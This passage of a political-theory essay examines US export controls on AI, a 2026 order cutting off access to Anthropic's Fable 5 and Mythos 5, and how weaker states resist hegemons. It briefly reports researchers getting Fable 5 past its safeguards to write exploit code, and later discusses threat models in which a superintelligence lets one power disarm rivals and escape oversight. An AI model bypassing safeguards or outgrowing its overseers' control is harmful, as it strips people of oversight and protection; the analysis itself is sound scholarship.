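No treaty yet governs who may use the most advanced AI. The United States decides much of this alone through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. No country has a decisive lead in AI, but American companies design most of the best AI chips and build many of the strongest models, so these laws already give Washington power over what other countries can do with AI. A defender of the argument from the existing order can therefore cite control over AI as an inequality that states already live with.

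### How American rules reach foreign-made chips

Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American firm is involved, and the chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American machines and design software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can treat goods made abroad with American technology as if they were American exports, so the factory needs an American licence to deliver the chips. A factory that ignored the rule would risk fines and, worse, losing the machines, spare parts and software it depends on.

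The rule dates from 1959, but Washington used it sparingly until its campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In 2019 the United States barred American firms from supplying Huawei without a licence, but Huawei kept buying chips from factories elsewhere. In May 2020 the Commerce Department widened the rule to cover chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment, and in August it extended this to almost any chip meant for Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped deliveries to Huawei in September 2020. Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

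In October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same method to a whole country. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips, so American engineers there had to stop. Chinese factories could have bought Japanese and Dutch machines instead, so Washington spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to impose their own controls, which they did in 2023. When Washington widened its rule on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. Some of this was ordinary influence, since both governments had their own worries about China. But they negotiated knowing that Washington could extend its rule to their companies if they refused.

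### A ranking of the whole world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted every country into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get practically none. Every other country was limited to a total of roughly 50,000 of the then-leading chips from 2025 to 2027, and its government could double that limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

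Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were in the middle tier, though the United States had promised to defend them as NATO members. The European Commission objected that the rule treated parts of the European Union differently.

The ceilings never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the administration complained about the damage to American innovation. The limits were meant to hold China back, but by December, less than a year after they were set, Donald Trump was willing to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China one of its better chips in return for a quarter of the revenue. Poland, which had faced a limit under the rule, benefited from its removal, mostly because of what American companies wanted.

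### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such uses. Only selected organisations that defend important computer systems could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

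Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. It took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone in the world, Americans included. (Some accounts mention ninety minutes' notice, but Anthropic's do not.)

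Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. News Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Anthropic understood from officials that their concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

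Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and it had advertised Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026).

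On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and had agreed to report malicious activity. It had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, as Lutnick put it in a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

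### Rules that nobody could have read in advance

The June order does badly even on Lovett's fairly undemanding test of arbitrary power, which requires only effective public rules. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, calls a licence requirement for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented. One of the regulations that Lutnick cited to block Canadians' access concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia but not Canada.

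The department had sent Anthropic a private "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company. Kessler told the committee that such letters need no formal approval from the departments that review licence applications.

Some checks did operate. Members of Congress questioned the order within a week, and an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. But a nurse in Lyon who used Fable 5 had no member of Congress to write to and could only hope that some American's complaint would also help her.

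Her position was not entirely secure before 12 June either, since Anthropic could have withdrawn the model and had alone been choosing who received Mythos. The order added a government's decision to the company's. This makes the case more useful for step 1 of the argument from the existing order, which concerns the unchecked power of *states*.

### What the allies said and asked for

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. According to Newsday (2026), their host, Emmanuel Macron, said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Canada's leader, Mark Carney, treated the episode as a lesson about relying on a few American companies. According to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of European reactions, the British MP and former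 minister Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

The allies also asked for exemptions. According to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), delegates talked to Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner about a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted models. The summit ended without a deal. Macron criticised the order in public while Trump was his guest, so by Pettit's straight-talk test the allies did rather better than Japan had in its tariff talks, but they were still asking an American official for permission to use the models.

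The organisations using Mythos 5 lost the most. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 of them, in more than fifteen countries, had been given access to look for weaknesses in systems such as power, water, health and telecoms. Anthropic says no other model is as good at this work, so any replacement would be worse. When Lutnick began to reopen access on 26 June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to some American organisations.

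### Is dependence on AI worse than dependence on a currency?

In *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), the economists García-Herrero and Dutta argue that every state except the United States and China now depends on one or both of them for AI, and that this is worse than depending on the dollar.

García-Herrero and Dutta first argue that AI reaches further into a country's daily life than a reference currency does. They see a reference currency as mainly useful for payments, whereas governments are building AI into administration, health care and defence. Officials may not notice how much they rely on it until it is already in their code and contracts. This forecast is reasonable, but the June order is weak evidence for it, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. García-Herrero and Dutta also understate the dollar's reach, as the sanctions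 on the International Criminal Court's judges showed. For now, most countries would probably suffer more from losing access to dollars than from losing the best American AI.

Their second reason is that switching AI systems is much harder than switching currencies. A state can write a trade contract in another currency fairly easily, they say, but it cannot quickly rebuild the models, data centres and chips that its hospitals and courts depend on. This compares an easy step in one system with replacing the whole of the other. Leaving the dollar altogether is also very hard, as Europeans learned when their companies would not use INSTEX to trade with Iran. And replacing one AI model can be easier than replacing a currency, because a hospital can use a French model even if no other hospital does, whereas a company gains little from a currency its suppliers refuse. Their claim is much stronger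 for chips. A new chip factory takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

García-Herrero and Dutta's third reason is that time to build alternatives is running out. The dollar's position took decades to become established, but countries are committing themselves to AI suppliers within a few years. Long contracts for data centres do limit a government's choices, but the leading model changes every few months, and customers can switch if they design their systems to accept several models. The third reason becomes convincing if one country's lead helps it pull further ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its AI research. In that case, late starters might never catch up, however much they spent.

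Of the three, the difficulty of replacing chips seems the strongest reason to think that dependence on AI already exceeds dependence on the dollar.

### What holds the power back

Suppliers need customers, and *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that Macron told reporters nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lutnick's stated reasons for ending the order were the new safeguards and Anthropic's promises, and he did not publicly credit foreign customers.

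The order also hurt Americans, but partly because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners and so could not cut off foreigners alone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare to block them. Once they have done so, a similar order would hurt American voters much less, and foreigners would lose some of the protection they had when Americans were affected too.

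Open-weight models are a fallback that no one can cut off by letter, because a government can download the published weights and run them on its own computers indefinitely. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among those that reproduced the demonstration in Amazon's report. But these models become outdated quickly, Chinese companies can stop publishing new versions, and running them requires chips. Still, chips that a country already owns keep working when relations worsen, so they are a safer purchase than access to a model on someone else's servers.

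Middle powers also hold parts of the supply chain that the United States needs. Taiwan makes the chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory. In principle, these three countries could respond to a cut-off with one of their own. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate under the same rule that it used against Huawei. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American arms or soldiers. So far the Dutch have used their control of ASML's machines mainly to support American policy towards China.

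### What governments have done since

By late 2026 few governments were trying to match the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can do so alone. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Macron promised more funding for French AI as insurance in case cooperation failed. The European Commission had already proposed large public computing centres and laws to reduce reliance on American technology companies. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the G7 lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models.

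García-Herrero and Dutta recommend a compromise between independence from foreign suppliers and trust in them. Middle powers would pool enough computing capacity to keep essential services running through a cut-off, so that they could negotiate to restore access. The two accept that members would still depend on the United States or China, and claim only that the dependence would become reversible. They cite as a precedent EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputer programme. Its German machine, JUPITER, runs on Nvidia chips, so the programme shows that pooling is useful but also that it still relies on an American supplier.

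Diplomacy has produced less. In the autumn, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control the most advanced models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the joint statement promising but only a call to action, and notes that Britain did not sign it. The British government was instead planning stronger cyber defence and considering mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents.

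The main US framework is an executive order of 2 June under which developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials can then help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use this process. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 release to approved partners at the White House's request. None of these arrangements gives foreign governments any rights.

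### What the episode means for the argument

The order is some of the best evidence for step 1. Washington cut off the whole world's access to an AI model, including for countries it had promised to defend, by sending a letter to one company. It did not need a decisive strategic advantage to do so. A defender of the argument can add that AI hegemony would only let Washington issue more orders of this kind.

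The case for step 2, that the condition is tolerable, is weaker. Foreign users regained access to the models in July, and allied governments mostly asked for access instead of retaliating. But these governments also complained, and several have since used money or diplomacy to limit the harm from another loss of access.

The June order was bearable largely because it was short, rival companies sold good substitutes for most purposes, and Americans lost access too. A decisive lead would remove the substitutes. The organisations that had been using Mythos 5 came closest to that situation, since they had nothing as good to turn to. There is no sign that any of them suffered a serious attack in those weeks. A defender may reasonably say that 18 days without one tool is a small sacrifice for American innovation, but Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so nobody in Paris or Seoul knew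 on 12 June how long the order would last.

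## How dependent states have resisted or escaped

Allied governments mostly responded to the June order by asking for access, but weaker states have sometimes refused what a stronger one wanted and got away with it. These cases weaken step 1 of the argument from the existing order, because power that others can successfully contest is at least partly checked. They may also help explain why many people find the present order bearable. But if countries tolerate American power partly because they can sometimes defeat it, AI hegemony would merely extend the present order only if they could sometimes defeat that power too.

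### Iceland's fishing disputes

Iceland had no army and about 220,000 people in the mid-1970s. Between 1952 and 1976 it extended its fishing zone from three nautical miles to 200 in four disputes with Britain, the later ones known as the Cod Wars. It largely won all four.

British trawler owners responded to Iceland's first extension of its fishing limit, to four miles, by keeping Icelandic fresh fish out of Britain, one of Iceland's main markets. Jóhannesson (2003), in *Did he matter?*, reports that British officials privately thought this ban probably broke Britain's treaty obligations, but hoped it would make Iceland give in. In 1953 the Soviet Union agreed to supply Iceland with oil in exchange for fish. Jóhannesson says that Washington, worried that a NATO member was turning to Moscow, pressed Britain to have the ban removed. Guðmundsson (2006), in *The Cod and the Cold War*, finds less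 evidence of American pressure, though the United States made it easier for Iceland to sell it frozen fish. The trawler owners ended the ban in 1956.

Iceland's other advantage was the American base at Keflavik. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Henry Kissinger told President Richard Nixon that the base would remain very important, especially for detecting Soviet submarines. When Britain planned to send warships to protect its trawlers inside Iceland's new 12-mile limit in 1958, Icelandic ministers threatened to leave NATO and expel the Americans. Two years later Iceland's prime minister, Ólafur Thors, told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but could not give way, because the communists would then take over the government. In 1961 Britain accepted roughly the terms Iceland had offered before the dispute began.

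The disputes of the 1970s were rougher. Icelandic patrol boats cut the wires of British trawlers' nets, and British frigates and Icelandic boats repeatedly collided. In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. The two countries settled a few months later on terms that let a small number of British trawlers fish for only six more months.

The base may not have been the main reason for this last victory. Guðmundsson says the United States finally pressed Britain to give in, but he thinks Britain surrendered because a 200-mile limit was clearly about to become the general rule in international law. British leaders had also told the West German chancellor that his government overrated Iceland's importance to NATO. Steinsson, in *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?*, emphasises domestic politics. Voters on both sides pushed their leaders to escalate,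 but British leaders faced less pressure than Icelandic ones, so they could concede more when the quarrel began to endanger their security.

Iceland was also using America's needs against Britain, not defeating America itself. After the Cold War the United States had much less need of the base. *To the Edge of Nowhere* (Jóhannesson, 2004) reports that Washington announced in 2003 that it would remove its last fighter aircraft from Iceland within a month, then postponed the decision when the Icelanders protested. In 2006 Washington decided to close the base without Iceland's agreement. *How Should the US Treat Greenland?*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, reports that Iceland's prime minister called this a "breach of trust".

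### Leaving an alliance

The French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command without first threatening to do so, and informed Lyndon Johnson in a letter of 7 March 1966. According to Vaisse (2009), de Gaulle had tried and failed to reform NATO from within. His government gave the allies until 1 April 1967 to remove their headquarters and bases. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, puts the number of allied soldiers stationed in France at nearly 30,000. Johnson overruled advisers who wanted a harder response, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium.

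France gave up little protection when it left NATO's military command in 1966. It remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, it had tested its own atom bomb in 1960, and a Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany to reach it. It chose to return to the command in 2009.

New Zealand faced more serious consequences. In February 1985 its Labour government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the US Navy would not say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States stopped joint exercises and much of its intelligence sharing, and in 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but it did not impose trade sanctions. New Zealand put its ban on nuclear ships into law in 1987 and still has it. The country is about 2,000 kilometres from its nearest large neighbour, Australia, which is friendly, so its people could do without an American guarantee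 fairly easily.

The Philippines, a former American colony, got American troops to leave by rejecting a new treaty when its agreement on their bases expired in September 1991. President Corazon Aquino had negotiated the treaty, which would have let the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for ten more years in return for about $200 million a year. It needed the approval of two-thirds of the Philippine Senate, but the senators voted 12 to 11 against it. The last American troops left in November 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and a volcano had wrecked Clark, the other large base, so Washington had less reason to fight for Subic Bay than it would have had ten years earlier.

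The Filipinos later found that sending American troops home had drawbacks. By early 1995 China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, and in 1998 Manila signed an agreement that allowed American troops to return for exercises. American forces now have access to nine Philippine bases. A defender of the argument can cite this as good evidence that people prefer American power to the alternative. It is better evidence than the presence of troops who never left, because the Filipinos had tried living without them. But the Filipinos were also able to send the Americans home and later invite them back on different terms.

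Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance ten years before de Gaulle's letter. After an uprising in October 1956, the prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced on 1 November that Hungary was withdrawing from the Warsaw Pact and would be neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died, some 200,000 fled the country, and the new government hanged Nagy in 1958. The Hungarians were determined, but no other power was willing to fight for them, and Soviet leaders thought losing Hungary would be worse than the consequences of invading it.

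France's exit was fairly secure, because an American attack would have destroyed the alliance it was meant to preserve, and France had nuclear weapons. A defender of the argument therefore cannot count the exit as something that Johnson allowed out of kindness. Republican theorists would have reason to object if only his good nature had stopped him from treating France as Moscow treated Hungary, since France would then have been as dependent on a kind master as anyone in Pettit's examples.

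CEPA recounts that the Soviet invasion of Hungary also led Iceland's new government to drop its plan to send the American troops home.

### Britain at Suez

Britain was one of the world's three nuclear powers when it attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, after Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal. But it depended on confidence in the pound, which many other countries used for trade and held in reserve. Investors began to sell pounds, and in November Britain lost about an eighth of its gold and dollar reserves trying to hold up the pound's value. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and Washington would not support one until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt.

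Britain could have let the pound fall, but this would have made imports more expensive and cost the other holders of sterling a lot of money. Nobody else could lend as much as the United States, and the Soviet Union was threatening Britain with rockets. The government accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and in early December promised a full withdrawal. Within days the IMF made $1.3 billion available.

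A weaker state succeeded in the same crisis. Egypt's army lost the battle, but Egypt kept the Suez Canal because both superpowers wanted its attackers to leave.

### Oil and rare earths

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output month by month and stopped selling oil to the United States, which was arming Israel. Exporters also raised their price, including Iran, which did not join the embargo. A barrel rose from about $3 before the war to nearly $12 by January.

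The Arab governments ended their oil embargo in March 1974 without achieving their aim of getting Israel to leave the territories it had occupied in 1967, but oil stayed expensive for more than a decade. In December 1973, British intelligence thought the United States might seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi. It did not, although those countries could hardly have stopped it by themselves. The exporters were able to raise the price because they acted together. If only one had cut its output, customers would have bought from the others.

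China needed no partners to restrict its rare earth exports in 2025. These metals are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and many machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April, after Donald Trump imposed steep new tariffs, Beijing required export licences for seven of them. Some American and European carmakers soon had to stop production lines for lack of magnets.

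In May, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions after China promised in June to release more rare earths, and in July it agreed to let Nvidia sell China an AI chip that it had blocked in April. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter), Henry Farrell quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saying that China had "cornered the market". In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs), Farrell and Abraham Newman write that other states had begun to put the same kind of economic pressure on the United States that it had long put on them.

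In October China went further, announcing that it would also require licences for many foreign-made products containing even a small amount of Chinese rare earths. The rule closely resembled the American one on foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but after he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export controls. China won a truce and some concessions, but Washington kept its limits on the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

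Few countries could do what China has done. It has the world's second-largest economy and its own nuclear weapons, and it does not rely on American soldiers.

### Outlasting a stronger army

The United States had more than 540,000 troops in South Vietnam in 1969 and had dropped more bombs on Indochina than in all of the Second World War. North Vietnam and its allies in the South could not destroy this army, but they kept fighting until American voters and politicians no longer thought the war was worth fighting. American forces left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975.

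About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War. Vietnam's government later estimated that more than a million communist fighters and about two million civilians had died. Borghard (2021), in *Strategies of Coercion are Effective*, argues that American coercion often fails because the other side cares more about the outcome, and Vietnam is an extreme case. But the communists also needed weapons, many of which came from China and the Soviet Union. Fear of a wider war with those countries was one reason the Americans never invaded the North.

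On a theory of domination, a state that can win only with losses this heavy has a strange kind of freedom. If a slave can defeat his master only by losing a large part of his family, the master's power has a limit, but that does not make the slave's position tolerable. So the defender should not treat every successful act of resistance as evidence that the present order has adequate checks.

### How often threats succeed

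Famous cases are a poor guide to how often dependent states resist successfully. Iceland's victories are well known partly because they were unexpected, while Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Guatemala in 1954, where a CIA-backed force drove out an elected president, would give the opposite impression. Some political scientists have tried to collect cases more systematically.

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) looked for every case in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Scholars call this a compellent threat, while a deterrent threat, such as the promise behind a nuclear umbrella, is meant to prevent a change. Sechser found 210 compellent threats and recorded whether the target complied with the main substance of the demands.

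| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Most threats failed, and they failed more often when the state making them was stronger. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that strong states succeed only about a third of the time, and *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a 30 per cent success rate for nuclear threats of this kind.

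Sechser explains this pattern in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) by arguing that a state that gives in may look weak and invite further demands, and that powerful states tend to underestimate this risk and so offer too little in return for compliance. Pauly thinks that targets often refuse because they expect the strong state to punish them even if they comply. In both explanations, the weaker state resists partly because it fears what the strong state will do next.

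The figures also do not show that weak states usually escape. In 1939 Finland refused Stalin's demand for territory, so his threat counts as a failure. The Soviet Union then invaded, and Finland had to give up about a tenth of its land, more than Stalin had first demanded. Sechser separately records whether a state then took by force what it could not get by threats.

His data also exclude implicit demands, so they miss governments that do what a stronger one wants before anyone threatens them. He counts only threats of force, which excludes Washington's pressure on the pound in 1956 and its warnings to South Korea in the 1970s about losing American protection. Many of the threats he counts were between enemies. Japan made more threats than any other state, most often against China, which is weak evidence of how Japan fares under American protection today. Sechser presents the percentages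 as simple comparisons that need more rigorous tests. Strong states may fail more often because they demand more.

Still, a success rate of about 40 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the idea that strong states always get their way. Step 1 is too strong if it means that most states have no defence, but more plausible if it means that strong states have unchecked power over some matters, or over states that have no means of resisting them.

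### The means of resistance

These episodes suggest six means by which a weaker state can resist, and each depends on conditions that can disappear:

- Exit. The state has to be able to live without the relationship, and the stronger state has to find it too costly to drag it back.
- A rival patron. Some other power has to be able to replace what the stronger state withholds, as Soviet oil and markets did for Iceland, and it must want to.
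- Collective refusal. Members have to keep to the agreement when each could gain by breaking it. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, after many exporters had exceeded their quotas and new producers in the North Sea and Alaska had taken some of their customers.
- Something the stronger state needs. This works only until that state finds a substitute or stops needing it. The United States has been paying for new rare-earth mines and magnet factories since China's controls.
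- Greater resolve. The stronger state has to care about its own losses, or about the reaction of others, enough to stop before it has used all its force.
- Time. Leases expire, voters tire of wars and international law changes, but the weaker state has to survive in the meantime. Hungary got its free elections and saw the last Soviet soldiers leave, 34 years after Nagy tried to leave the Warsaw Pact.

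## Whether decisive AI superiority differs in degree or in kind

The means of resistance matter because they limit what a strong state can demand. Suppose a small state earns 100 a year under one patron and would earn 98 under another. Its patron can demand about 2 a year, in money or in favours worth as much, because the state would do better by leaving if asked for more. This limit holds whether the patron is kind or greedy, and it rises as the state's alternatives get worse.

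| The state's best alternative | Income if it leaves | Most the patron can demand |
|---|---|---|
| A rival patron | 98 | 2 |
| A rival patron, but the present one punishes the state for leaving | 88 | 12 |
| No rival patron, so the state fends for itself | 70 | 30 |
| None, because the patron can stop it from leaving | – | Whatever the patron can collect |

If the ceiling on a patron's demands rises from 2 to 30, the patron can demand fifteen times as much, but the state can still leave if asked for 31. If the state cannot leave, only the patron's own wishes limit what the patron takes. It seems reasonable to call a rise in the ceiling a difference of degree and the loss of the ceiling a difference of kind. If dependent states would lose the ceiling altogether, then step 3 of the argument from the existing order, that AI hegemony would differ from the present only in degree, is false.

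A state can also lose the ceiling on its patron's demands by agreeing to small ones. Suppose the patron asks the state to close its own AI laboratories. The state agrees because it would be slightly worse off if it left the patron. But without laboratories it would earn only 94 if it left the following year, so the patron can now ask for 6. Each demand is worth accepting at the time, but accepting it lets the patron make a larger one later.

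### What a decisive lead would take away

Forethought's January 2026 note on world government lists what the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to do. The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very fast and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wants, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop them from developing superintelligence themselves. Forethought admits that this is speculative, and also describes a future in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens. It expects that if a company built superintelligence first, the company's government would take control.

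If the list came true, a state could still leave the hegemon's alliance or stop using its AI, as France left NATO's command. But it could not build its own superintelligence, which is the step that would restore its independence. Even leaving might become very expensive if the hegemon's AI had made the country richer. If the AI raised a country's income from 100 to 1,000, going back to the old economy would leave the country no poorer than it is now, but it would lose 90 per cent of its income. The benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to share would therefore let the hegemon demand more, unless the recipients could keep them after falling out with it.

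Weaker states would almost by definition have no rival patron to turn to, because a state able to replace what the hegemon withheld would need comparable AI. In its plan for the middle powers, Forethought says that their only alternative to being supplicants is to credibly threaten to side with China, which might include selling it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. That threat gives them leverage only while China might win.

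Weaker states can resist a hegemon by jointly refusing to cooperate or by controlling a key supply, but both methods work only if the hegemon would miss what they withhold. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would produce 99 per cent of the world's output, so a boycott by every other country would be only a nuisance. Taiwan's chip factories and China's rare earths give their owners bargaining power because replacing them takes years, but a state with automated research and construction might replace them faster.

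Greater resolve helped North Vietnam because American voters grew tired of the losses. A hegemon that could disarm its opponents without bloodshed would not face that pressure from its voters, who might also have less influence over it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, and that democratic checks would probably not survive this.

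The remaining option is to wait, as Iceland did until international law shifted in its favor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition of decisive strategic advantage under which the holder can keep its position indefinitely, so waiting would not help. The effect of time is also part of why Matolcsi expects AI supremacy to be more stable than American primacy was in 2000. He pointed out that the world is much less unipolar 26 years later. China and others brought that about by growing, without having to defeat the United States, and a hegemon that controlled everyone else's AI could prevent such growth.

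Today these means of resistance fail separately. Iceland lost its bargaining power over the American base when the Cold War ended, but it could still trade with whomever it liked. If one state had a decisive lead in AI, they would fail together, because each depends on something the strongest state cannot do, replace or prevent. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) finds a similar pattern in the case of a superintelligent AI with authority over humans. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature, which can replace its governor. If an AI's overseers could not judge its work at all, Rost argues, its explanations, its answers and the threat of removal would all become useless at once. He describes this as "the loss of a background condition" rather than as each check becoming harder to apply.

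Rost is writing about overseers who cannot understand what they oversee. Japan's problem is slightly different, because its officials can understand an American president, but they would also have to judge what his AI systems were doing, and they might not be able to.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atom bomb, from August 1945 to August 1949, is the closest thing to a decisive lead in modern history, but it gave Washington little control. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and in June Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year and did not use the bomb. Soviet scientists, helped by spies in the American programme, tested their own bomb several years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

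A defender of step 3 can fairly cite the American nuclear monopoly. People at the time also thought the new weapon would put its owner in charge of the world, yet the Soviet Union, though poor and devastated by war, caught up in four years. However, the monopoly was weaker than it looked, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and Stalin's army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an attack.

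The monopoly also gave the United States no easy way to stop other countries from building the bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Preventing a rival's bomb in 1948 would have meant killing a great many people, which must have deterred some American leaders. If a hegemon could ruin a rival's AI project by corrupting its software, it could keep its monopoly with far less cruelty, and a fairly kind government might do it. The restraint of the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what a leader in AI would do.

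Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, whereas the atomic bomb was a single weapon. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence and leaves rivals subject to its will. The United States never had a strategic monopoly over the Soviet Union, even when it was the only country with the bomb.

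### Why a lead might stay contestable

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could undo nuclear deterrence. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up. If they could see where a project was heading, they could also interfere with it early.

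The speed of a transition to superintelligence matters because coalitions take time to form. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a country or company becomes a hegemon if its power becomes self-sustaining before the others can recognise the threat, combine and act. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all won at first by moving faster than their opponents could organise, and lost after they slowed down. The United States and the Soviet Union had time to become allies against Hitler, even though they detested each other's systems. On this view, a transition that took ten years would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a fast one. A reader of the post replied that copies of one AI could cooperate far better than separate people or firms, so a single developer might outgrow the limits that used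 to stop large organisations.

But these coalitions formed against conquerors. As Lake noted, states under American leadership have not combined against the United States. The argument from the existing order assumes a benevolent hegemon, whose good behaviour might keep other states from forming a coalition until it was too late for one to work.

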